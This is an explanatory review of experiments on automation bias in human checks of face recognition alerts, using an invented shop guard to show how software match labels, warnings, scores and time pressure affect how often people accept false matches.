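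The careful guard in the invented shop therefore has a sensitivity of 2.12 and a criterion of −0.22, which is a slight lean towards yes, while the swayed guard has a sensitivity of 1.28 and a criterion of −0.64. On these figures, the alert made the guard both readier to say yes and worse at telling the women apart. If it had only lowered the criterion, a guard who accepted half of the false matches would also have accepted 98% of the true ones, and the shop would have caught more of the people on its list.

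Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, found the milder pattern in an experiment with 290 people. Participants looked at sets of 16 words and judged whether a given theme was present. Some worked alone, some got a yes or no recommendation from an AI that was right 70% of the time, and some got tools for exploring the evidence with no recommendation. Neither overall accuracy nor sensitivity differed significantly between the groups. But a recommendation lowered people's criterion, their threshold for saying the theme was present, by about 0.2 to 0.3, and knowing more about the task did not prevent this. People who explored the evidence without a recommendation kept roughly the same criterion as those working alone, but they took about 48 seconds a puzzle, compared with 29 for those who got a plain recommendation.

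Solving word puzzles is very different from guarding a shop door, and the participants who worked alone were very reluctant to say yes, so a push in that direction did little harm. The warning about measurement still applies to shops. A shop that tracked only how often its guards were right could see no change after installing the software, even as the mistakes shifted from letting thieves in to sending away customers like Helen.

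Some deference to an alert is also sensible. The odds that a particular shopper is listed are 1 to 999 before an alert and 9 to 10 after one, so a guard who wanted as much evidence after an alert as before it would be ignoring useful information. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023) likewise concludes, from signal detection theory, that the best checker uses a more lenient criterion when the system has raised an alert and a stricter one when it hasn't. Automation bias is deference beyond this sensible amount.

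### The flight simulator experiments

Most research on automation bias goes back to the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, who published *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* in 1999. Skitka describes the experiment in detail in *Automation*, her final report to NASA. Eighty students flew a simple simulated aircraft. They had to keep a moving circle on target with a joystick, press a button at points along a map and respond when a gauge went into the red. Half of them also had a computer aid that announced these events and told them what to do. The researchers told this group that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges never were.

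The aid failed to flag six of 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, compared with 0.18 for students without it. Skitka calls these errors of omission, in which people fail to notice a problem because an automated aid didn't flag it. The aid also gave six false instructions, which the gauges contradicted. Students followed an average of 3.92 of them, and only one student followed none. Following an automated instruction without verifying it, or in spite of contrary evidence, is an error of commission.

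Sending Helen away on a false match is an error of commission. An error of omission would be failing to notice a man threatening a cashier because the phone showed no alert. The human check can catch only errors of commission, since it starts with an alert. In the invented shop, one of the 10 listed visitors sets off no alert, and a guard who has stopped watching the door will miss him.

The students underestimated the aid's reliability, putting it at about 81% on average when it was 94%, but they still followed most of its false instructions. They got about 89 of the 100 events right with the aid and 84 without it. An imperfect aid can therefore be worth having and still lead people into mistakes they would hardly ever make alone.

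Students flying for course credit may not have cared much about crashing, but Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes a trial in which pilots got a false engine fire message during a simulated flight. The researchers had reminded them of five other signs of fire, yet almost all of them shut down the engine. Afterwards, the pilots said on a questionnaire that such a message alone wasn't enough to diagnose a fire. A shop guard is in a harder position than the students or the pilots, because the guard has no gauge that is always right, only two pictures that may look alike.

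Skitka's group then tested three remedies on 144 students. Flying in pairs rather than alone made no significant difference, and neither did showing the word "Verify" with every instruction. Students taught about the two kinds of error followed an average of 2.59 of six false instructions, against 3.84 after ordinary training, but they missed just as many silent events. This offers modest support for the AI Act's emphasis on awareness, although the trained students still followed more than 40% of the false instructions.

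The co-pilot's failure to help matters for any two-person check. The pilot and co-pilot watched the same screen, and the co-pilot also had sums to do, so their checks were hardly independent. Other research suggests that people also do less when they work in pairs, which psychologists call social loafing. According to *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, studies of a simulated chemical plant found that people cross-checked the automation less when they had a partner. In one of them, the two partners together checked no more of its decisions than one person did alone.

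Later reviews have found automation bias well beyond aviation. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) cites Lyell and Coiera's 2017 meta-analysis of medical studies, in which wrong computer advice made a wrong clinical judgement 26% more likely. But effects vary widely. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, correct alerts cut prescribing errors by 58.8%, and incorrect or missing ones raised them by 86.6%. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that the bias persists with newer AI tools and seems to depend on the task, the interface and who is accountable.

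### Crying wolf, and getting used to being right

A guard whose phone alerts are wrong more than half the time may stop taking them seriously. Researchers call this the cry-wolf effect, and Manzey's team measured it in a simulated chemical plant, where 56 participants responded to quality alarms while ordering supplies. The share of genuine alarms ranged from 10% to 90%, depending on the group. Participants ended up responding to about 16% of alarms when 10% were genuine, and to nearly all of them when 70% or more were. Of the 35 people whose alarms were right half the time or less, 16 ignored more than nine in ten.

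The invented shop, at 47%, falls in that range. But ignoring alarms was reasonable in the first experiment, because participants could not find out which ones were genuine and gained as many points for a right response as they lost for a wrong one. When Manzey and colleagues let people check an alarm against reliable data, which took about eight seconds, the cry-wolf effect shrank dramatically. So being able to check alarms can itself keep guards from ignoring them. Adding another task changed how people used the option, however, which is a concern for a guard who is also covering the self-checkouts.

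Studies disagree about whether false alarms also change how people behave when there is no alert. *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning* (2014) reports that false alarms affect both how people respond to alerts and the precautions they take without one. Manzey's team saw no sign of the second effect. If it is real, a guard who has had a week of false alerts might watch the door more closely, which would be a small benefit.

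Long runs of correct alerts cause the opposite problem, complacency. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the least experienced radiologists' accuracy fell from about 80% to 20%, and that of the most experienced fell from 82% to 46%. Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, a review of 35 studies, point out that a more accurate system can therefore make the bias more likely.

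More accurate software can leave a shop better off even if it makes the guard less careful. Suppose the invented shop's supplier cuts false alerts from one in 1,000 innocent visitors to one in 10,000, and the guard becomes so complacent that he accepts every alert. The shop then approaches about one innocent person a day, compared with two under the old software and a careful guard, and 90% of its approaches are correct. However, the guard no longer catches wrong alerts, so if somebody uploads a batch of bad photographs, he will act on the false alerts they cause.

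### What the guard stands to lose

The evidence a guard should require also depends on how bad each mistake would be. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) uses the standard rule from signal detection theory, in which the best threshold depends on how good or bad each outcome is. After an alert in the invented shop, the odds against a true match are 10 to 9. If both mistakes are equally bad, the guard should accept the alert once the evidence from comparing the faces favours a match by slightly more than 1 to 1. If turning an innocent shopper away is five times as bad as serving a listed one, that evidence has to favour a match by more than 5.6 to 1.

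Helen might set it roughly that way, but the guard faces different consequences. If a listed thief walks out with the whisky, the manager will want to know why nobody acted on the alert. If the guard sends Helen home without her milk, she may never complain, and the shop may never learn who was right. Suppose that missing an offender is five times as bad for the guard as wrongly approaching a customer. Under the same rule, the guard would then accept Helen's alert even when the face comparison favours a non-match by up to 4.5 to 1. Training in face comparison would not fix this, because the guard may already be comparing the faces well.

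A guard may also press "no match" to avoid confronting a stranger, which is unpleasant and occasionally dangerous, particularly if the alert on the phone includes a record of past violence. Whether this outweighs the pressure to accept the alert probably depends on the shop and on what happened to the last guard who made a mistake.

*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) cites a 2010 review which found that bias tends to increase when a system recommends a specific action instead of only helping people analyse the situation. If so, an alert reading "Ask this person to leave" would be riskier than one showing two photographs side by side. Skitka suggested to Aviation Today that people treat computers as authority figures and feel less responsible for a task they share with one. Her own data fit this. Students who felt the aid had taken over responsibility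 made more errors of both kinds, although they answered that question after flying and may have been making excuses.

Jovchevski and colleagues separate weak automation bias, where people don't look at the contrary evidence, from strong automation bias, where they look at it and still defer to the machine. They associate the weak form with negligence. But they don't count errors caused by an unreasonable workload as automation bias, so a shop that gives its guard two seconds per alert can't blame the guard's psychology for the result. Alberdi and colleagues (2009) similarly object to the term "over-reliance", which they think hides several different mechanisms and leads organisations to prescribe training that addresses only some of them. A guard who never looked at the pictures probably needs more time, or a colleague on the tills, while one who saw that Helen's face was different and confirmed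 the match anyway might have done better if the phone had shown the faces before the percentage.

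## Experiments on how a computer's match sways people comparing faces

Most of the classic evidence on automation bias comes from cockpits, clinics and control rooms. A smaller group of experiments uses faces, which is much closer to the case of the guard looking from Helen to the phone. Psychologists call the guard's task unfamiliar face matching, because the viewer knows neither face. Carragher and Hancock (2022), in *Simulated Automated Facial Recognition Systems as Decision-Aids in Forensic Face Matching Tasks*, give a usual error rate of 10–20% with good photographs and above 30% with the more varied pictures people see in practice. They add that people have only moderate insight into their own ability at the task.

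### Choosing from the software's shortlist

Australia's passport office uses face recognition software to catch people who apply for a second passport under another name. The software compares the applicant's photograph with more than a million on file and shows the eight most similar faces to an officer, who decides whether the applicant is among them. White, Dunn and colleagues (2015), in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, recreated this task with real passport photographs. In half of the lists they replaced the lowest-ranked face with an older photograph of the applicant, and in the other half all eight faces belonged to other people.

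They tested 24 passport staff who check such lists as part of their job, 48 students and members of the public, and seven facial examiners, who investigate suspected fraud in detail. Everybody had 18 seconds per list. The passport staff and the untrained group each judged 48% of the lists correctly, while the examiners managed 69%. Answering "not here" every time would have scored 50% but caught no fraudsters.

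Experience on the job made no measurable difference to the passport staff's scores. Their service ranged from two months to 26 years, and individual officers scored between 20% and 85%. A shop would probably find a better checker by testing its guards on faces than by picking the longest-serving one, and White and colleagues recommend much the same for passport offices.

The examiners missed the applicant's real photograph about as often as everyone else, but they picked a stranger far less often. Picking a stranger is the mistake that gets an innocent shopper removed. The study included only seven examiners, and it can't show whether training, natural talent or the habit of discussing cases with colleagues made them better.

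The software also made the task harder by finding close lookalikes. Participants did slightly better on applicants who weren't white, the reverse of the usual result in studies of mostly white viewers. White and colleagues suggest that the software found closer lookalikes for white applicants because it had many more white faces to search, since about three quarters of Australian passport holders are white. If they are right, a longer watchlist gives guards more comparisons to make and makes them harder, which is a drawback of a shared national list like Facewatch's.

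Checking a shop alert is easier than this task in one respect, because the guard compares a face with one listed person rather than eight. The passport photographs were also taken years apart, nearly ten on average for adults in the first of the two experiments. The 48% figure is therefore a poor guide to how often guards make mistakes. The finding that people who did this work every day were no better at it than students does carry over to shops.

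### A label beside the faces

White's participants saw the faces the software had selected, but not whether it rated any particular one a match. In *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching*, Fysh and Bindemann (2018) showed thirty students 210 pairs of photographs, of which only 15 showed two different people. Each pair had a coloured label, "same", "different" or "unresolved", modelled on the screens of staff who supervise airport passport gates. The labels were right for 60% of the pairs, wrong for 20% and "unresolved" for the rest. The researchers warned the students that some labels were wrong and asked them to ignore every label.

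The labels swayed the students' judgments. When both photographs showed the same person, the students were right 81% of the time with a correct label and 72% with a wrong one. When the photographs showed different people, they were right 69% of the time with a correct label and 61% with a wrong one.

Another thirty students were instead told to check each pair carefully before deciding, which is closer to what shops ask of guards. The labels influenced their answers more. Accuracy on same-person pairs fell from 85% with a correct label to 66% with a wrong one, and on different-person pairs from 70% to 48%.

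The 48% figure matters most for Helen, because a false match on a guard's phone shows two different women with a "same" label. Students who were trying to check accepted 52% of such pairs, about the same share as the swayed guard in the invented shop. They accepted 31% when the label was "unresolved". A correct "different" label hardly helped them.

Each student saw only three different-person pairs with a wrong label, so the 48% is based on 90 judgements. Fysh and Bindemann ran a further experiment in which the labels were never wrong for the first 140 pairs. In the last 70, the gap between correct and wrong labels on different-person pairs grew to 39 points, but each student saw just one wrongly labelled different-person pair. The direction of these results is more reliable than their size. The students did not follow the labels blindly, since they rejected 15% of the correct "same" labels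 in the checking experiment.

Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, tested many more people and found a smaller effect. They recruited 376 paid volunteers in Maryland and analysed the 343 who correctly judged two pairs of celebrity faces. Each volunteer rated 12 difficult pairs on a seven-step scale, from "absolutely certain these are different people" through "not sure" to "absolutely certain this is the same person". One group saw no labels. The others saw each pair labelled "same person" or "different people", and the researchers attributed these labels to a computer for one group and to a human for another. Half of these volunteers saw a given pair with one label and half saw it with the other, so any difference in ratings between the labels came from the label and not from the faces.

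| Label on the page | Different-person pairs accepted as the same | Same-person pairs accepted as the same |
|---|---|---|
| "Same person" | 25% | 72% |
| None | 19% | 70% |
| "Different people" | 17% | 66% |

Near the middle of the scale, the labels moved answers by a whole step. Volunteers who saw "same person" were about as likely to answer "somewhat certain this is the same person" as those who saw "different people" were to answer at least "not sure". Averaged over all answers, the shift was about 0.4 of a step, and it was statistically clear for only six of the 12 pairs.

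A guard's phone never shows "different people", so the fair comparison for an alert is between the first two rows, 25% and 19%, whose margins of error overlap. The study gives strong evidence that opposite labels lead people to different answers, but weaker evidence that a "same" label makes them accept more false matches than no label does. In signal detection terms, the labels changed how much evidence the volunteers wanted, but not how well they told faces apart. Fysh and Bindemann may have found a stronger effect partly because they told their students that most labels were right.

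Labels from a human influenced people's judgments just as much as labels from a computer. Yet 18% of the volunteers asked about other people's ability to identify someone said they didn't trust it, compared with 8% of those asked about computers. This strengthens the concern about the AI Act's two-person rule, because a second checker who can see a colleague's "confirm" may be swayed by it as well as by the computer's match.

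### The helped person and the system alone

The labels in both of these studies were wrong far more often than those of a good commercial product, so neither study could show whether a person using accurate software does better than the software alone. To measure this, Carragher and Hancock had people in the UK judge 84 pairs of faces online without help, then another 84 with an on-screen line that began "Computer says". Half of the pairs showed the same person and half showed two different people.

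The answers came from a real face recognition program. It had judged all 168 pairs correctly, which left participants no errors to catch, so the researchers reversed its answers on the pairs it had found hardest. In the first experiment, the altered answers were right on 82 of 84 pairs, or 97.6%, and the researchers told participants this figure before they began.

| Who decides | Correct | Wrong answers in 84 pairs |
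|---|---|---|
| Person without help | 75% | about 21 |
| The same people, helped by the system | 83% | about 14 |
| System alone | 97.6% | 2 |

The 53 people in the first two rows clearly improved with the help. Practice doesn't explain the improvement, because a comparison group that worked without help throughout stayed at 75%. But the people who had help still made about seven times as many mistakes as the system would have made alone.

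Most of those mistakes must have come from participants overturning correct answers. The system was wrong on only two pairs, so even a participant who accepted both errors made about 12 more mistakes on pairs where the system was right. Participants overruled it that often despite knowing that it was right more than 97% of the time.

Participants also failed to correct the system's errors. Each participant saw one pair of different people that the system had labelled "same". On these pairs, accuracy fell by about 15 points compared with people who had judged the same faces without help, while in the comparison group it fell by about three points. With so few pairs, this is weak evidence by itself, but it agrees with the studies of labels.

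A human and a system can in principle do better together than either does alone. *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches* explains that the human would have to correct the system's errors and defer to it when the human is mistaken. It is hard to know which of them is wrong, and Carragher and Hancock's participants seem to have had little idea which answers to doubt.

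Carragher and Hancock also tested a common argument for the human check, that software makes silly mistakes anyone would notice. They gave one group a system that was right on 76 of 84 pairs and wrong only on very easy ones, which at least 89% of people had judged correctly without help. They predicted that this group would beat its system, because it only had to reject some obvious errors and follow the rest of the answers. The group scored 83%, against the system's 90.5%. On sensitivity, the researchers' main measure, there was only moderate evidence that people did worse than the system, but they did not beat it. Their accuracy on the easy pairs dropped when the system was wrong, though by less than on hard pairs, so people do resist somewhat when the faces are plainly different.

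When the system was right only 55% of the time, participants did about as well as they had done alone, even when the researchers had told them only that it would be right on "most" pairs. People apparently notice when a system is poor and stop relying on it.

In a later study by the same researchers, *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (Hua, Hancock and Carragher, 2025), 129 Americans judged each pair of faces alone, saw the answer of a system that was right 92.3% of the time, and then gave a final answer. The photographs vanished after two to ten seconds. People's final answers were again less accurate than the system alone. When the system was wrong, their final answers were worse than their first ones, so judging the pair first did not fully protect them from its errors. Having a guard compare the faces before the percentage appears may therefore not be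 enough to solve the problem. The one exception is in *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams*, which reports that a relatively skilled subgroup did better with a system's help than the system did alone, although the average participant did not.

### Which errors reach the shop door

In these experiments, having a human make the final decision removed some errors and added others. When the system was accurate, the human check added more errors than it removed. The consequences for Helen depend on which kind of error the check adds.

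Carragher and Hancock's percentages combine two kinds of error. A participant who says "different" about two photographs of the same person has missed a match, which in a shop would mean letting in somebody on the watchlist. Only the opposite error, accepting a false match, would lead staff to turn away a customer who isn't on the watchlist.

The system's correct answers helped people more when the two faces belonged to the same person. Accuracy on those pairs rose by about 12 points more than in the comparison group, compared with about 6 points more on pairs showing different people.

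In the laboratory, people sometimes overruled the computer when it had correctly judged two faces to be different, which created false matches. A shop guard can't do this, because the guard's phone shows an alert only when the software finds a match. Rejecting an alert either spares an innocent person or lets in someone on the list, so the guard's check can remove false matches, and the only errors it can add are missed matches. For the same alerts, even a careless check leaves Helen no worse off than if the shop acted on every alert automatically. She is worse off only if the shop relies on the check to justify a lower match threshold, or cameras it would not otherwise have installed.

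Whether the check reduces errors overall depends on how many of the alerts are right. For example, the phone might show 100 alerts to the careful guard from the invented shop, who accepts 90% of true alerts and 20% of false ones.

- If 50 of them are right, the guard correctly rejects 40 false ones and wrongly rejects 5 true ones.
- If 95 of them are right, the guard correctly rejects 4 false ones and wrongly rejects 9 or 10 true ones.

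This guard makes fewer mistakes than a shop that acts on every alert until about 89% of alerts are right, and more above that. Carragher and Hancock's results therefore don't transfer directly to shops. Their system was right 97.6% of the time on an even mix of pairs, but in a shop with few thieves and many innocent customers, half the alerts can be wrong. If a shop considered turning away an innocent customer five times as bad as missing a listed person, the guard's check would still help until nearly 98% of alerts were right.

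### What photographs on a screen leave out

The participants in these studies were mostly students, paid volunteers and people recruited online, who may have cared less than a guard would. White's passport staff did no better than the untrained group, though, which weakens this objection. The effect of using photographs is harder to judge. A guard sees a live person who moves and talks, and may notice that Helen is a head shorter than the listed woman or has a tattoo on her hand. But the watchlist picture may be a grainy still from a ceiling camera, while most of the experiments used clear pictures taken from the front.

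Some guards also know the people on the list, and people find familiar faces much easier to compare. A guard who was there when the woman threatened the cashier might see at once that Helen is someone else. Guards are more likely to know the people listed at Foodstuffs, where each store has its own list, than in a Facewatch shop.

The experiments measure how people judge whether two faces match. Pressing "same" had no consequences for participants, who did not have to ask a stranger to leave or worry about an angry customer or a manager. A guard's decision to remove someone also depends on these pressures.

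### Newer software and harder mistakes

The software in White's study is more than ten years old. *Detection of false positives by human reviewers* (Edakoth, Howard and colleagues, 2026) reports that modern systems can miss fewer than 1% of true matches while wrongly matching fewer than one in a million pairs of different people, at least with the kind of photographs governments use. The remaining errors involve people the software rates as very similar. Edakoth and colleagues asked whether these people also look alike to humans.

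Researchers took the highest-scoring pairs of different people from four current commercial systems, at looser and stricter match thresholds, and showed them without labels to 801 untrained volunteers. Each volunteer judged nine of these pairs and three pairs that did show one person. At the loosest threshold, where the software wrongly matches between one in 1,000 and one in 10,000 pairs, the volunteers accepted 8.5% of the false matches as the same person. At the strictest, where it wrongly matches between one in 100,000 and one in a million, they accepted 21%. They recognised only 67% of the genuine pairs.

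Shops need the strict end of this range because the software compares every customer with every face on the list. If the invented shop's watchlist held 1,000 faces, 10,000 visitors a day would mean about 10 million comparisons, so its ten false alerts a day would be one wrong match per million comparisons. Edakoth and colleagues expect people to do even worse with false matches that pass such a strict threshold, and the alert would also bias a real guard towards answering "same". On this evidence, an untrained guard would probably accept more than the 20% of false alerts that the careful guard accepts.

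A stricter threshold is still better for customers, just as more accurate software was in the invented shop even with a complacent guard. If the shop loosened the threshold to one wrong match in 100,000 comparisons, the guard would get about 100 false alerts a day. Accepting 21% of them would mean approaching about 21 innocent people, more than the ten who set off an alert at the stricter setting. But if Helen is one of those ten, the guard is less likely to catch the mistake than at the looser setting.

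Edakoth's four systems were about equally accurate, but in the strictest range people accepted false matches from some nearly twice as often as from others. Buyers usually compare products on the software's error rates, and current testing standards don't cover how well people catch its mistakes. The study is limited because the researchers deliberately chose the hardest pairs in each range and used only sharp, well-lit photographs, which shop cameras don't always produce.

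A more promising way to combine people and software is to have the person judge the faces independently, then merge the two judgments with a formula. Phillips, Jeckeln and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Unlocking the power of partnership*, using the answers of 73 people, from students to forensic examiners, and a program from 2015. They scored accuracy on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The program alone scored 0.947, and averaging its ratings with each person's raised the mean score to 0.962. But about a quarter of the combinations did worse than the program alone. Combining helped when the two were similarly accurate, and a person could score up to about 0.09 lower than the program and still improve the result.

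As software improves, fewer people are accurate enough to improve on its results. The newer program that Carragher and Hancock used made no errors on photographs from the same test, so nobody could have improved on it there. People may be able to help more when shop images are poor, but this method requires the person to judge before seeing the computer's result, and a guard who compares two faces in response to a phone alert already knows what the software concluded.

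## Experiments on what makes people lean on the computer more or less

Most volunteers in the face-matching studies had decent pictures and unlimited time. A guard may see a customer in a hood for only two seconds, on a busy evening, after a week of mostly correct alerts. Researchers have tested several of these conditions, but mostly one at a time, so nobody knows their combined effect.

### Two seconds to look

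Hua and colleagues showed each participant some pairs of faces for two seconds, some for five and some for ten. On average, people were right 65% of the time when judging alone and 79% after seeing the computer's answer. Seeing the answer improved accuracy most on the two-second pairs, where people also changed their minds more often, on about 18% of pairs compared with 15% at ten seconds. Relying on the computer when rushed was sensible because it was right far more often than they were. With its help, people were nearly as accurate after two seconds (77.6%) as after ten (79.8%).

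The researchers also expected rushed people to accept more of the computer's mistakes, but the result is unclear. On pairs the computer got wrong, seeing its answer cut people's accuracy by 44% of its starting level at two seconds, 45% at five and 31% at ten. This roughly fits what they expected, but each person saw only two wrong answers at each speed, one false match and one missed match, so the differences could easily be chance. The published figures combine the two types of error.

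The pattern was clearer for how sure people were of their own answers. When the computer was wrong, participants who had only guessed changed their answer to match it 33% of the time, compared with 7% for those who had been definite. A short glimpse or a blurred photograph probably also makes an alert more persuasive, because it leaves the guard unsure.

A guard with a minute is not this rushed. Hua and colleagues cite studies in which people with no time limit took five or six seconds per pair of faces, and others in which people were less accurate when limited to two to four seconds. A minute is long enough to compare two faces if the guard spends ten seconds of it looking at them instead of walking towards Helen.

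### When false matches are rare

People may also miss false matches because they rarely see one. Passport officers rarely meet an impostor, and a shop with very good software would rarely get a wrong alert. Melina Mueller and colleagues recreated this in *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches*. They showed Londoners 160 pairs of men's faces, of which only 16 showed two different men, much like a shop where 90% of alerts are right. Participants rated each pair without help, then again with help from a system that got every pair right. One group of 54 saw the system's similarity score, and another of 56 saw only the word "match" or "mismatch".

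Both groups improved by about the same amount, and nobody scored 100%, although copying the system's answers would have achieved that. Those who saw only the verdict were more inclined to answer "match", even on their first, unaided look at a pair, and this was already clear within the first 40 pairs. As a result, they made more mistakes on the pairs that showed two different men.

The system never made an error in this experiment, so nobody had to reject a false match labelled "match", as a guard would need to do. The finding applies to shops indirectly, because a long run of correct matches can lower a guard's standards for the next face before the system gives its result.

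Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, tested mismatch rates of 50%, 10% and 5%. Their 78 participants were more inclined to answer "match" when mismatches were rare, but their accuracy did not measurably change. In the 5% condition each person saw only two mismatched pairs, so the experiment could have missed a real effect.

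More than half of the alerts in the invented shop are wrong, so its guard won't forget that false matches happen. A guard could forget this only if the software were more accurate.

### Trusting the system

In *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams*, Carragher, Sturman and Hancock truthfully told 160 Americans that a face recognition system would be right on 95% of pairs, then asked whether they trusted it to help them. All but 30 said yes. With its help, average accuracy rose from 82% to 91%. The median gain was 10 percentage points among people who trusted the system and about 6 among those who didn't. Neither group did as well as the system alone.

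Participants seem to have expected this. Before using the system, they predicted an average score of 81.5% with its help, even though they knew that accepting every answer would get them 95%.

Trust helped here because the system was nearly always right and people's main mistake was to overrule it. Each person saw only two wrong answers, and the researchers reported overall accuracy, so the study doesn't show whether trusting people accepted more false matches. In the invented shop, where most alerts are wrong, a guard who trusted each alert as much as these participants trusted their 95% accurate system would approach a lot of innocent people, so the study isn't a reason for shops to hire guards who trust the software.

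General attitudes to AI may not matter much. Mueller and colleagues gave one group a ten-question survey on trust in AI, and the answers were unrelated to how much the system's help improved their scores.

### Covered faces

Shoppers wear hats, scarves, hoods and sometimes masks. Barragan and colleagues tested the effect of masks by adapting Howard's experiment with "same person" and "different people" labels. They recruited 150 volunteers and, for one group, digitally added a mask to one face in every pair.

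When two different people were labelled "same person", volunteers accepted them as a match 21% of the time with bare faces and 33% of the time with a mask. At those rates, the invented shop's ten false alerts a day would lead to about two wrong approaches with bare faces and more than three with masks. No group judged masked faces without labels, so some of the increase may come from the mask itself. But the labels clearly mattered more with a mask, as the gap between the two labels in people's criterion for calling a match more than doubled, from 0.21 to 0.45.

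The masked group was also as confident as the unmasked group, although it was less accurate. Guards looking at a customer in a scarf may therefore not notice that the comparison is harder, or that they are relying more on the alert.

### Percentages, layouts and criminal records

Italian police use an image-search system called SARI Enterprise, which compares a suspect's photograph with more than 10 million images and lists the 50 most similar, each with a similarity percentage. Officers are sometimes told to disregard the percentages. Naser, Tessitore and colleagues (2026), in *Testing the effects of presentation modality and presence of similarity percentages*, tested whether people can disregard them. They randomly divided 180 people, mostly young adults with no police training, into nine groups of 20. Each participant completed ten trials, studying a face for five seconds and then looking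 for it in a list of 50. Half of the lists did not contain the face.

When the face was absent, people who saw the list as a grid wrongly picked somebody from 28% of the lists, compared with about 40% for people who saw the faces four at a time or one at a time. The percentages made no statistically reliable difference overall. But among people who saw one face at a time, which is closest to an alert on a phone, wrong picks rose from 24% without percentages to 44% with them, and to 52% with percentages plus an instruction to ignore them. This is only a hint, because the groups were small and the test for such a pattern fell just short of statistical significance.

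The people who had to ignore the percentages while viewing one face at a time also opened the side-by-side comparison more often, about 47 times each against 27 for those who saw no percentages, but they did no better. Across the whole experiment, people who made more comparisons picked more wrong faces. People who found the task difficult probably compared more, so this doesn't show that comparing faces causes mistakes.

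A candidate's criminal record may matter more than the computer's confidence score. In an American experiment, *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, Stewart and Kukucka (2025) gave 149 people a picture of a robber and three candidates, all presumably innocent. In one task, each candidate had a randomly assigned confidence score of 98, 90 or 84. Participants rated whoever had the 98 as looking most like the robber, but they were equally likely to pick any of the three. In another task, each candidate had a randomly assigned biographical note, and participants most often picked the one with a record of similar crimes.

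Most participants failed the attention check, which weakens both results. Still, a Facewatch alert resembles the note about past crimes, because it shows the type of offence on the same screen as the faces.

### What hiring and lending can tell a shop

None of these studies tests what happens when a system's errors fall mainly on one group of people. The closest large experiment comes from the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house research service. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 hiring and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each professional chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs, for either a job or a loan, and earned more if a chosen applicant had done well on an earlier task.

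A third of the participants chose without recommendations. Another third got recommendations from a model that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest got them from a model that strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers warned this last group that relying on the model could lead them to discriminate.

The participants followed both models to the same small degree. Even when a model clearly favoured one applicant, they chose that person only about 55% of the time. The researchers concluded that the main problem was aversion to the advice, and most participants would have earned more by following it. Still, this weak influence changed which groups were disadvantaged. People choosing alone somewhat favoured women, people with the neutral model showed no gender preference, and people with the biased model favoured men. The biased model also led people to discriminate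 against Italians.

Much of this doesn't apply at a shop door, because the professionals had to pick one of two people and had no photograph that could prove a recommendation wrong. But the experiment shows that people who often disagree with a system can still pass on its bias. If a shop's software produced more false matches for Māori customers, guards who overrode half of its alerts would still approach more innocent Māori customers than other innocent customers.

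The professionals' own preferences also mattered, about as much with a model as without one. So a guard who more readily gives some customers the benefit of the doubt would add a second bias, which would not show up in a count of overrides.

In follow-up interviews with 13 participants, people said they would put their company's interests before their own view of what was fair. They also complained that nobody told them whether their decisions had been right, and they wanted clearer guidance on when to override. Supermarket guards could have the same complaints. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends giving people both guidance and data on their own performance, but the experiment didn't test either.

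### Which remedies stop people accepting false matches

Most of these researchers measured overall accuracy, which a remedy can raise just by making people overrule the computer less often. That would not help Helen, who needs people to reject a "same person" label when it is wrong.

**Warnings** look promising until the results are split by label. Barragan's team repeated the masked-face experiment with 497 new volunteers and told some that the computer was right 65% of the time and others that it was right 95% of the time. The pull of the labels shrank from 0.45 to 0.16 and 0.25, and the researchers concluded that awareness of errors reduces the bias. These are the shares of different-person pairs that volunteers accepted as a match:

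| What volunteers saw | Label "different people" | Label "same person" |
|---|---|---|
| Bare faces, no warning | 16% | 21% |
| Masked faces, no warning | 13% | 33% |
| Masked faces, "65% accurate" | 24% | 29% |
| Masked faces, "95% accurate" | 21% | 32% |

The warning mainly made people less willing to believe the computer when it correctly labelled two faces as different. They accepted false "same" labels almost as often as before. Guards only get "same" labels, so on these figures a warning would spare between one and four of every 100 customers like Helen, a difference well within the margin of error.

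Kokje and colleagues found much the same with 94 students, whom they told that a system was 95% accurate, 70% accurate or of unknown accuracy. The system was actually the same in every case and was right about 93% of the time. The description made no reliable difference to how the students handled its mistakes. A guard can't follow Fysh and Bindemann's instruction to ignore every label, because the check starts with an alert.

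**Showing a score** gave mixed results. Mueller's participants were less inclined to answer "match" when they saw a score instead of a verdict. When Kokje's team showed a similarity percentage alongside the verdict, accuracy rose by only about one point, and only on pairs the system got right. The percentage also made people surer of their answers. Any score in a shop alert comes alongside a verdict, because the phone buzzes only when the software has found a match.

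The scores could still be useful if the phone displayed them differently. In Kokje's experiments, the system's errors clustered close to its cut-off. Mueller's team rescaled the scores to put the cut-off at 0.5, the middle of the scale, so participants could see when a match had only just qualified. In a shop with a threshold of 93%, a score of 94% is among the weakest matches the guard will see, but it looks nearly certain. Labelling it "only just above the limit" would cost the supplier very little and be easy to test, but it wasn't tried on alerts in any of these experiments.

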